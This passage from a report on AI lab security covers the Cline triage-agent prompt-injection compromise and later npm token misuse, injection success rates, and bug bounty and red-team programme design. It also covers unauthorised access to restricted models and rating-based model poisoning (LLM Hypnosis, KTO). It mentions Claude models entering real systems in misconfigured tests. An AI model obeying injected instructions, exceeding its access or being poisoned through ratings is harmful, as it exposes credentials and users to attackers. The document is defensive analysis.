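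In Microsoft's laboratory test, the attack also got past both the model's tendency to refuse to print keys and a GitHub scanner that looks for known types of credential. These filters rely on recognising a secret when it appears, so they are much weaker than keeping the secret out of the agent's reach. Microsoft began the research after seeing real prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several companies.

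### Cline's unauthorised release

Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool that runs on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it isn't a frontier developer itself. But its case is the clearest example of a flaw in AI triage preceding harm to users.

On 21 December 2025, about two weeks after the PromptPwnd disclosure, Cline added a Claude agent to respond to new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone on GitHub could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands. The triage job couldn't change Cline's code, and its only secret of much value was the Claude API key.

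But the triage job shared stored files with another job, which published a test version of the software every night. Someone who controlled the triage job could reach the credentials for publishing software by tampering with files that the nightly job would later load. Checking the triage job's own permissions would not have revealed this danger. Willison (2026) also identifies the shared storage as what made the attack possible.

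#### A report that nobody answered

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists his attempts to report it. On 1 January he used GitHub's private reporting channel and emailed Cline's security address. He then wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, to its chief executive on 18 January, and to the company again on 7 February, but all he ever received was a ticket number.

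For 39 days, Cline did not act on a private report about its AI agent, which continued to respond to anyone who opened a public issue. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Cline then had to replace every credential an intruder might have copied. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

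On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that users didn't need to do anything. It later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

#### What the attacker published

On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. One warning sign was that the release came from an ordinary account, whereas earlier ones had come from Cline's automated system.

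The release stayed up for about eight hours, and Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be smaller, because automated systems download packages too.

Cline says the impact was low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous in this setting because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer. He also points to a critical flaw in older versions, although the release installed the latest one, which presumably had the fix. No one is reported to have used these copies to do further damage, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute something much worse.

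Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code and no unauthorised versions of its code editor extensions, which reach far more people. It had successfully replaced the credentials for the main extension on 9 February.

The triage flaw probably led to the theft of the token. Cline treats it as the cause, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the intrusion to a particular public issue. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this route.

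The thief probably already had the token when Khan published, so his post is unlikely to have caused the bad release eight days later. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything, and the vulnerable workflow disappeared half an hour after his post. If the token was already stolen by then, Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the report in January, and could still have prevented the release by deleting the right token in February.

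### How far does model training help?

When Khan tried his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, the agent followed the hidden instructions every time. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and developers have since made their models much harder to hijack.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trains a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earns a reward when its prompt injection works, while the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In one test against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

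OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its products. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. A hostile bug report is an indirect attack, because the instruction arrives in material written by someone other than the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

That leaves a failure rate of 0.21%, or about one attempt in 480. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.21%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 attempts and an 88% chance after 1,000.

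Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation probably exaggerates the risk. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 worked 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have worked. In a restricted coding environment, by contrast, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

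Repeated attempts still help attackers against newer models. When the security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5, the figure in a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, and none of the attacks worked in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. Despite these large improvements, a company that publishes software can't easily accept even a 2% chance of losing its release credentials, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

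Attempts cost almost nothing because GitHub accounts are free and an attacker whose issue fails can open another. Anyone can also read a public repository's workflow files, so an attacker can copy a project, test attacks on the copy in private, and use only a working one on the original. Microsoft believes it saw someone doing this with a copy of a well-known documentation project. The original project's maintainers might have seen only one odd issue and none of the earlier failures.

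### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. It describes GitHub's system for running AI agents in workflows, which gives the agent read-only access by default.

Limiting the triage agent to read-only access would have made the attack on Cline much harder, because the agent could not have run commands or altered the files it shared with the nightly job. Cline has removed its triage agents and says any future ones will be read-only. But a read-only triage agent isn't very useful, since someone has to copy its suggestions into the project by hand. In GitHub's design, the agent lists its suggested changes, and a separate job with limited permissions applies them after automated checks. The project decides in advance which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as three proposed code changes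 per run. The checks can also remove links and secrets.

An agent needs an API key to reach its own model. To keep the key secret from the agent, GitHub puts it in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. The agent can use the model but cannot read the key, so a hostile issue cannot make the agent leak it. Agents that write code also need many files and programs, and GitHub accepts some extra complexity to provide these without exposing credentials.

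Human approval is harder to get right. InfoQ (2026) describes changes in GitHub's system as subject to approval, but by GitHub's own account, automated checks do much of that work. That is reasonable for labels, which a maintainer can easily undo. A person needs to review any change to code or documentation by looking at the change itself. In the copied documentation project, the agent proposed an addition that could have stolen visitors' login sessions but would have been invisible on the finished page, so a reviewer who looked only at the page would have approved it.

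Separate release credentials protect users if the other measures fail. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly test versions under a different identity, because the credentials for those versions could also publish the normal one. He also said that jobs with release credentials shouldn't load shared stored files, even if that makes the jobs a few minutes slower. Cline's release jobs no longer load these files. Cline has also replaced its permanent npm token with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run, so there is no lasting token to steal.

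The same separation matters for a lab that publishes coding tools, because its customers and often its own engineers install them. The lab also needs a reliable way to cancel a leaked credential. Cline's staff must now test the old credential to confirm that it no longer works, because in February the management page showed nothing wrong.

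## Bug bounty programmes

OpenAI fixed its login flaw within a day of Hacktron's report, whereas Cline took no action on Khan's report for weeks. OpenAI may have acted faster partly because it runs a bug bounty, so it already had a place to receive reports, people to sort them and money to pay for them. But a bounty also invites strangers to send material that looks like an attack, and staff have to take it seriously.

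### From report to payment

OpenAI launched its Bugcrowd programme in April 2023. The people who handle a report learn different things along the way:

| Who | What they do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Finds the flaw and explains how to reproduce it | How the flaw works, often before the lab knows |
| Platform | Receives the report and later pays the reward | The report's contents and who gets the money |
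| Triager, at the platform or the lab | Checks the claim and rates its urgency | A way into the lab's systems that probably still works |
| Engineer | Reproduces the flaw and fixes it | How far an intruder could have gone |
| Public | Reads the report if the lab allows publication | Usually a flaw that no longer works |

Bug bounty programmes require researchers to trust the developer a good deal. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, only the first person to report a flaw gets credit, and only if the company changes its code or settings as a result. Anyone who reports the same flaw later normally can't see the earlier report. OpenAI does promise to explain in detail why it has lowered a report's priority.

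OpenAI's bug bounty programme has relaxed its rules on publication. In 2023 it banned researchers from publishing the flaws they had submitted. TechTarget noted that such bans have long frustrated researchers, because a company can fix a flaw quietly and leave its finder without credit. By 2024, researchers could publish once OpenAI's security team gave permission, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

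### What researchers may test

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder means well. Bounty programmes therefore offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI let researchers test only the systems it listed as in scope and use only their own accounts unless it agreed otherwise. If a flaw exposed other people's data or confidential company data, researchers had to stop testing, report the flaw and delete any copies of the data. Anyone who made threats to get a response lost the protection.

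The 2023 rules also excluded social engineering, which means deceiving people instead of attacking software. A researcher could not have used the bounty to test whether OpenAI's staff would open a malicious file from someone posing as a ChatGPT user, as SweetSpecter tried to get them to do a year later. The exclusion is sensible, since without it thousands of strangers could try to phish employees, but it means that a lab has to hire someone to test that route.

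OpenAI treats most failures of the model itself separately. Its 2024 bug bounty rules excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, because the company can't fix them one at a time like ordinary bugs. Researchers could report them through a separate form, without payment but with safe harbour.

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account bans. Flaws that give someone access to data or functions beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's security programme instead. The safety bounty excludes most jailbreaks, except in private campaigns for selected testers.

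The safety programme runs on Bugcrowd under the security programme's rules, with some additions, according to SecurityWeek. At launch it paid up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The security programme's maximum was much higher. This gap is hard to justify by harm alone, because the victim of a data theft is unlikely to care whether the thief used a software bug or prompt injection. It more plausibly reflects how hard it is to verify a model's failure and fix it permanently.

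### What a flaw is worth

OpenAI's maximum reward was $20,000 in 2023 and rose to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings in 2025. In November 2026 it rose again, to $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Before bonuses, the maximum is still $100,000 for an exceptional finding and $30,000 for other critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform.

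Few researchers earn close to the maximum reward. Soon after OpenAI launched its programme in 2023, Fortune (2023) found that the average reward was $1,287.50 and that most were between $200 and $300. One researcher had received $6,500, the most OpenAI then paid for an ordinary finding.

The same company may also pay very different amounts for flaws it considers urgent. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, received $2,000 in 2026 for a report with Bugcrowd's top priority rating.

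Google is restructuring its rewards to focus on complex memory safety flaws, SecurityWeek reports. These are errors in how a program uses a computer's memory. The flaw in the image component of OpenAI's forum was a memory safety flaw.

### Was $6,500 too little?

Hacktron's $6,500 reward matched the top of the ordinary range in OpenAI's 2024 rules but was 6.5% of the maximum for an exceptional finding.

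In *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, the technology blogger Trent (2026) criticised the $6,500 reward as small relative to the value of what the researchers could reach. He cited Theo Jaffee, who argued that a buyer who wanted to copy the code would have paid far more, and suggested figures of "1,000 times" and "$100 million". A thousand times the reward is $6.5 million, far less than the second figure. Trent thinks the exact multiple doesn't matter, because a less responsible team would not have stopped and reported the flaw.

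He is right that the access was worth more than $6,500, but a bounty doesn't have to match what a criminal would pay. Someone selling stolen access has to find a buyer, trust that person to pay, and risk prison. The buyer also takes a risk, because the company may close the route at any time. Most security researchers would not consider selling even at ten times the price. A lab that tried to outbid every foreign intelligence service would run out of money for engineers to fix the bugs.

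A better test is whether the reward makes it worthwhile for honest people to look for flaws and report them, and by that standard $6,500 still seems low. Split equally among three researchers, it comes to less than $2,200 each, before the cost of the AI models they used. Hacktron also gained publicity and later a contract to test OpenAI's connections to outside services. These may be worth much more to a small firm than the reward, but a researcher who has no company to promote, or who finds a serious flaw that makes no headlines, can't count on them.

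OpenAI seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism. In November it raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, and the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. It also offered to top up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days, but Hacktron had received its payment on 1 September, about a month too early to qualify.

### The forum was off limits

The argument over what a bug bounty programme covers matters more than the argument over what it pays. OpenAI's rules excluded the forum, even though its code could be reached through it. Researchers who follow such rules may leave untested the route most useful to attackers, who have no reason to avoid it.

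OpenAI had good reasons to exclude its forum from the bug bounty programme. The forum ran on Discourse's servers, which OpenAI can't authorise outsiders to attack. Testing could also have exposed members' data or taken the site offline.

OpenAI did control the connection between the forum and its own login. In 2023, connections to third-party services were among the things it wanted researchers to examine, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to pay for the login flaw but not the forum flaw.

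But the researchers could hardly have demonstrated the login flaw without controlling a site that used the login. A lab could solve this by running a test site connected to the same login system but containing only fake accounts. Researchers would have permission to take over the site and show what its tokens give access to, without touching a real forum or an employee's account.

Without such a site, Hacktron's legal position was uncertain. The researchers had entered other people's accounts after sending their first report, which the 2024 rules did not allow without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI thanked and paid them, but if the same wording still applied in July 2026, it had no obligation to protect them. Other researchers may be less willing to rely on the company's goodwill, and clear legal protection may matter more than a larger reward when they decide whether to report something. Hacktron's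 new contract gives it permission in advance but does not cover anyone else.

### When the researcher is the attacker

A good vulnerability report often includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. OpenAI now pays more for high-quality reports, and says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug and understand its impact. Triagers should therefore expect working attack code from strangers, and a mail filter that blocked everything suspicious would block many of the best reports.

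An intruder got into Sumsub's support environment through a malicious attachment submitted via a support platform, which shows the risk of opening a stranger's file on a machine connected to other systems. A bounty report would give an attacker an even better excuse for sending a strange file. A triager who opens it and sees the computer behave oddly may assume that the demonstration of the bug worked.

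An attacker can also build trust first, as TA419 did by opening with harmless emails. Someone posing as a researcher could report a few small, genuine bugs before sending a dangerous file. AI has made such bugs easier to find, so a record of good reports is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be. OpenAI's new loyalty scheme, which pays larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers, is a fair way to reward past work, but a researcher's tier should not affect how carefully anyone handles their attachments.

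A malicious bug report can target the software that processes it as well as the people who read it. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes in a project called Defense Factory. If a lab lets agents do this kind of work from outsiders' reports, it needs to limit their access as strictly as it limits the access of agents that sort public bug reports.

### Dishonest triage staff

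A triager who wants to make money from an unfixed flaw can sell it, use it, or pass it to a friend who submits it elsewhere for a reward. Outsiders can also offer triagers bribes, as they did to Coinbase's support agents.

Monitoring for staff who open an unusual number of records is a poor way to detect theft of vulnerability reports. A triager opens reports all day, and one serious flaw may be worth more than thousands of customer records. The triager can also remember how the flaw works without copying anything.

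Restricting who can open a report is more promising. OpenAI restricts internal access to the mailing list it uses for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' products. A lab can do the same with the reports it receives by letting triagers see only the cases assigned to them and moving the most serious ones to a small internal team as soon as someone recognises their severity. Researchers can also bypass the platform's staff by emailing OpenAI directly.

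A platform's commercial interests can differ from its customers' interests even when nobody is dishonest. The researcher Rogers complains of a platform urging a customer to reward a completely wrong report to encourage the reporter to try harder next time. The platform needs active researchers, so small consolation payments may suit it, but they give researchers an incentive to send the customer more bad reports.

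### Too many reports

Worthless reports are an old problem. Bugcrowd's founder described the initial response to OpenAI's programme in 2023 as "noisy". AI has made the problem much worse, because a person can now produce a long, plausible report without understanding the software or checking that the flaw exists.

Machine-written reports put defenders at an economic disadvantage. Suppose such a report costs $1 to produce and an accepted report earns $1,287.50, the early average at OpenAI. The sender breaks even if OpenAI accepts about one report in 1,300, but reviewers still have to assess the other 1,299. Raising the rewards lets senders profit at even lower acceptance rates.

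In July 2026, GitHub responded to a flood of AI-generated reports by splitting its bug bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google responded more bluntly to the same problem by pausing its open-source programme. A private programme keeps quality high by admitting people with a good record. But if a company stops reading the public queue carefully, it may miss an important finding from a newcomer.

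Uzonyi's report is the kind a tired triager might dismiss. Its title begins "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH", and it claimed that ChatGPT had leaked other users' personal and health information. Chatbots can invent convincing records of people who don't exist, and OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded such inventions from the bounty. Uzonyi calls the case a triage failure and says OpenAI accepted the report only after it was reopened. Bugcrowd's page for the report lists the problem as accepted and fixed.

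Limiting how many unresolved reports a new account can have would reduce spam while still letting newcomers report a serious flaw. Anyone with hundreds of guesses would have to choose which to send. The limit would have to apply across all of a person's accounts, which is difficult to enforce if opening another account is free. A small refundable deposit would deter more spam, but it would also turn away people who found a flaw by accident and don't care about the reward.

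### Testing a claim safely

A triager can often test a claim without opening the reporter's attachments. The written description should explain which system is affected, what the reporter did and what happened. If it doesn't, the triager can ask for a clearer explanation in plain text.

The lab can next check the claim against its own records. OpenAI could confirm Hacktron's pull request from its GitHub records without running the researchers' exploit. In a case like Uzonyi's, an employee could check whether the people and conversations in the supposed leak exist. A triager at an outside platform normally can't check this and shouldn't have the access needed, so such claims need to reach the lab quickly.

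The lab can also ask for evidence that only real access would produce. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, anyone who claimed to have escaped the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had to include a description of the system they had reached. OpenAI published what that description looks like inside the environment, so a triager could quickly reject the common mistake of reporting an escape while still inside it. A liar could invent a different description, but it would be harder to fake a random phrase that the lab had placed on the protected system.

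Some flaws are too complicated to confirm this way. An engineer can then write a new demonstration from the reporter's explanation, which avoids running the reporter's program but may take days. If that isn't practical, the engineer can run the original program on a disposable machine with no company logins, saved passwords or connection to internal systems. The machine needs only a test copy of the affected product. Daelman took similar precautions when testing Google's triage agent.

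### Should researchers have to prove who they are?

OpenAI already checks identities in some private programmes. Applicants to its biology bounty give their name, affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These requirements are reasonable because a successful entry defeats safeguards against biological misuse, so the lab needs to know who has it. OpenAI (2026) raised the programme's top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

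Applying the same checks to every vulnerability report would be a mistake. Some people who find flaws have employers who would object, live in countries where the discovery could get them into trouble, or prefer to use a pseudonym. Others will give up if reporting takes too long. Rogers describes emailing reports of flaws in Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, and getting only a standard reply that the company did not accept security issues by email. Rogers persisted and used a bounty programme instead.

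Nobody has published a good estimate of how many reports a lab would lose by requiring an identity check. The best-known people to find flaws in labs' systems might well have passed one, since Hacktron's researchers run a company and RyotaK works for one. But the public mostly hears about people who want credit, so these cases are weak evidence about those who would rather stay anonymous.

Requiring reporters to verify their identity would also improve security only modestly. A verified researcher can still send a malicious file, knowingly or because someone has broken into their computer, and a foreign intelligence service can supply convincing identity documents. Triagers would still need to open submissions on a disposable machine. A lab can reasonably ask for identification when it pays a reward or grants special access, while still reading unpaid anonymous reports and fixing the flaws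 they describe.

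## Red-team and early-access programmes

Most bounty hunters test products that anyone can use. Red-teamers and early-access testers often receive something the public doesn't have, so labs usually choose them in advance.

### What testers receive and what they send back

Early-access testers get a model before its release, and some outside evaluators also get a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI (2026) explains that certain cybersecurity tests lower the safeguards to measure what the model can do. If the model refused to attack anything, the tests would not show its abilities. Anthropic uses outside partners for such tests because they offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone and an independent assessment.

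A few outsiders also see confidential documents. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on the Claude Mythos Preview model. It said it would show these passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

In return, testers send the lab their findings, which may include the model's dangerous answer and the method that produced it.

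Labs need to protect testers' submissions separately from access to early models. A lab can stop a tester from misusing an early model by cancelling the tester's account, but this does not help if someone steals a submission. A stolen method for defeating a public model's safeguards may work from any account until the lab fixes the weakness.

### The artists who shared Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists put up a web page that let anyone use Sora, OpenAI's then-unreleased video model. OpenAI had given them access as testers. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that the company had promised to treat them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. They believed it was instead using them for "art washing", or publicity suggesting that Sora was good for artists.

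The signatories objected to finding bugs without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A competition would reward only a few of them by screening their films, and OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They said they were not against using AI in art.

The letter says OpenAI had offered access to about 300 artists. Around 20 of them took part in the release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, which cites the Washington Post.

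The artists had access to Sora but no copy of it to give away. A developer who examined their page's code found that it passed visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers with a fixed set of login details, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI could therefore end the release by refusing the requests, and it did so after about three hours, according to both SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024) and the letter. It also suspended all the other artists in the programme. If each tester has a separate credential, a lab can cancel the leaked one without cutting off the other testers, but OpenAI may have worried that others would follow the group's example.

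Stricter identity checks would not have helped, since many of the artists signed the letter with the names they work under. OpenAI required testers to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details, but those terms depended on the testers' goodwill. A limit on videos per tester would have restricted the release even without it, but the artists had unlimited access, according to the letter.

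Treating testers well is also a security measure, because a tester with a grievance already has the access that an outside attacker would need to steal. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and nobody had to give feedback. This fairly answers the complaint about unpaid work, but not the one about approving videos.

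### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Three hours of public access to a video model did little harm, but Anthropic had much more reason to worry about Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic offered the model for defensive work to named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations.

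Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If so, data from the Mercor breach helped outsiders reach a restricted model about a week after the breach ended.

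The server for a restricted model should require a credential as well as the correct address. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report probably explains where the Discord group got its credential. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The key worked on several models, including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for roughly two weeks. ai.rud.is doesn't connect this incident with the Discord group, but the month, the vendor route and the length of access all match.

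Anthropic contained the incident quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the preceding two weeks are a better measure of how exposed the model was. Anthropic's first public statement said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, so it may have learned of the problem from Bloomberg.

Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, reports that three people were involved and that Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached any weights or customer data. The group reportedly described its motive as curiosity and did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic could check the claim about attacks against its logs if they covered the vendor's environment, but outsiders have to rely on the group's account.

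David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is a good reason to keep such programmes small, but stricter vetting of the partners would not have blocked the reported route, which went through a contractor working for Anthropic, not a Glasswing partner. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. The incident is weak evidence for that because the group had inside help, although an intelligence service could also try to recruit an insider.

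Least privilege would have helped more. People who label data may need to see answers from an unreleased model, but their platform's key should work only for the models they are judging, and only from that platform. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials and logs that show which model someone used and why. Short-lived credentials would have been a partial defence, since the contractors could have kept collecting new keys while the flaw stayed open. Logs are useful only if someone compares them with the list of people who should have access.

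#### Weaker safeguards by accident

The same risk report describes a second lapse that affected many more people. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human feedback vendors used its models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers about biology. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. In effect, they had the reduced safeguards that a lab would normally reserve for a few approved testers.

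The setting that turned off the classifiers' blocking also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because it had kept the conversations. It searched them and found 62 flagged conversations that were not part of red-teaming, and it saw no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

### Using a model and stealing its weights

Journalists often write that someone "leaked" a model when that person only shared access to it. Goldman rightly pointed out that the Sora release was much less damaging than a leak of the model's code and weights would have been.

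| | Someone who can use the model | Someone who has copied the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the lab cut them off? | Yes, by cancelling the credential | No |
| Can the lab see what they do? | Yes, if it keeps logs and checks them | No |
| Do the safeguards apply? | Yes, unless the lab has lowered them | Only if the thief chooses to keep them |
| What do they keep? | The answers they received | The model itself |

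Unauthorised use can have effects that last after access ends. If the Discord group had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in other companies' software, its members would still have known about those flaws after Anthropic cut off their access.

### Admission to current programmes

OpenAI's biology bounties have the clearest published admission rules. In 2025, applicants needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to submit their personal details and a 150-word plan (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also invited people from a list of vetted biology red-teamers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) still combines invitations with applications. Successful applicants join a dedicated platform, and a confidentiality agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

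Anyone can copy a name and an affiliation from a university's website, and the hackers known as TA419 have already impersonated AI policy experts by email. A lab can do out-of-band verification with little effort by calling the applicant's institution on a number it finds for itself rather than one from the application form.

Testers' circumstances also change after a lab admits them. When OpenAI moved its biology bounty from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, people who had applied to the earlier round did not have to reapply to OpenAI. This saves time, but a lab should still check occasionally that a tester has the same employer and controls the same account.

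Cyber-defence programmes have a harder problem, because a lab often admits an organisation instead of a person. Under Glasswing, Anthropic chose the partners, but it could hardly have known each of the thousands of employees who may have had access. A lab can require partners to name their users and give each one a separate login. Otherwise its logs will identify only the partner organisation and not the employee who used the model.

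Rules for outside evaluators need to cover their computer systems as well as their staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, Irregular, also tested models for Google, OpenAI and Meta, so four labs depended on the same setup. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners before they run unreleased models in such tests.

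#### Who can revoke access?

A lab that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw access quickly, but it doesn't always make that decision itself. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launch because of a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

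After the US order, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). About two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore trusted cyber defenders' access to Mythos 5 (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Defenders who rely on a restricted model for daily work therefore need a fallback, even if they have followed every rule.

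### Storing the findings

The June order also shows that one disputed jailbreak can get two products taken off the market, so rivals and governments, as well as criminals, may want to know what red-teamers have found.

Labs have said very little publicly about how they store red-team findings. A confidentiality agreement with a tester doesn't secure the lab's own copy. OpenAI has a research assistant for support tickets that lets employees search customers' complaints in plain language. Giving employees the same access to red-team findings would be a bad idea, because most of them don't need to read a working method for getting biological information out of ChatGPT.

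It would be safer to keep the findings in a separate store that only named employees can open, and to divide the work among them. An engineer needs the prompt to fix the safeguard but doesn't need to know whether the answer was scientifically correct, and a biologist can judge the answer without seeing the prompt. Once they have finished, the lab can delete the hazardous details and keep a record of what failed and when it fixed the problem. It may need to keep the prompt longer to test whether later models have the same weakness.

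AI triage is especially risky here because an agent that summarises successful jailbreaks reads the kind of material most likely to mislead it. Such an agent needs limits at least as strict as those for an agent that reads public bug reports.

There is no public evidence that anyone has used a red-team submission to break into a lab, but a malicious file in a submission could work as it did at Sumsub. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since Sumsub took about 18 months to find its intruder and labs don't have to publish every incident.

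### The cost of secrecy

Strict vetting can keep out the people most likely to embarrass a lab. A requirement for a track record favours established researchers over newcomers, and a lab that chooses its own testers may prefer friendly ones. Confidentiality agreements can then keep the testers a lab admits from speaking publicly. If a tester finds that a model's biology safeguards are weak and thinks the lab is responding too slowly, they can safely say very little in public under an agreement that covers every finding and communication.

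Warnings can also arrive late. Irregular told its four client labs about the fault in late July 2026, but the public learned of the incidents in stages, and Google was the last to disclose its own, in September. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Anthropic's feedback vendors got their missing biology classifiers in April, but the risk report describing the gap came out in August.

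Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working biology jailbreak could help someone do serious harm. But an agreement could require the tester to keep the method secret indefinitely and still allow them to disclose publicly, after a fixed period such as 90 days, that they found a serious failure and whether the lab has fixed it.

Anthropic's plan to let external reviewers read the redacted parts of its risk report is another good compromise. It would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic chose the reviewers, and if the reviewers could say publicly when they thought a redaction protected the company's reputation instead of public safety.

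## User ratings as training data

A red-teamer's report changes a model only after employees have read it and decided what to fix, whereas ratings can go into training unread.

### How a rating changes a model

A lab can train on ratings in two main ways. It can build a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like, and train the main model to write answers that score well. Or it can train the main model directly on the ratings. One direct method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Another, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only single answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it suits the buttons in a chatbot.

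Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, used KTO to study what one dishonest user could teach a model. Training with KTO tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ) ], where r = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the user's prompt, y is the model's answer, and f is the rating, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
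- θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training.
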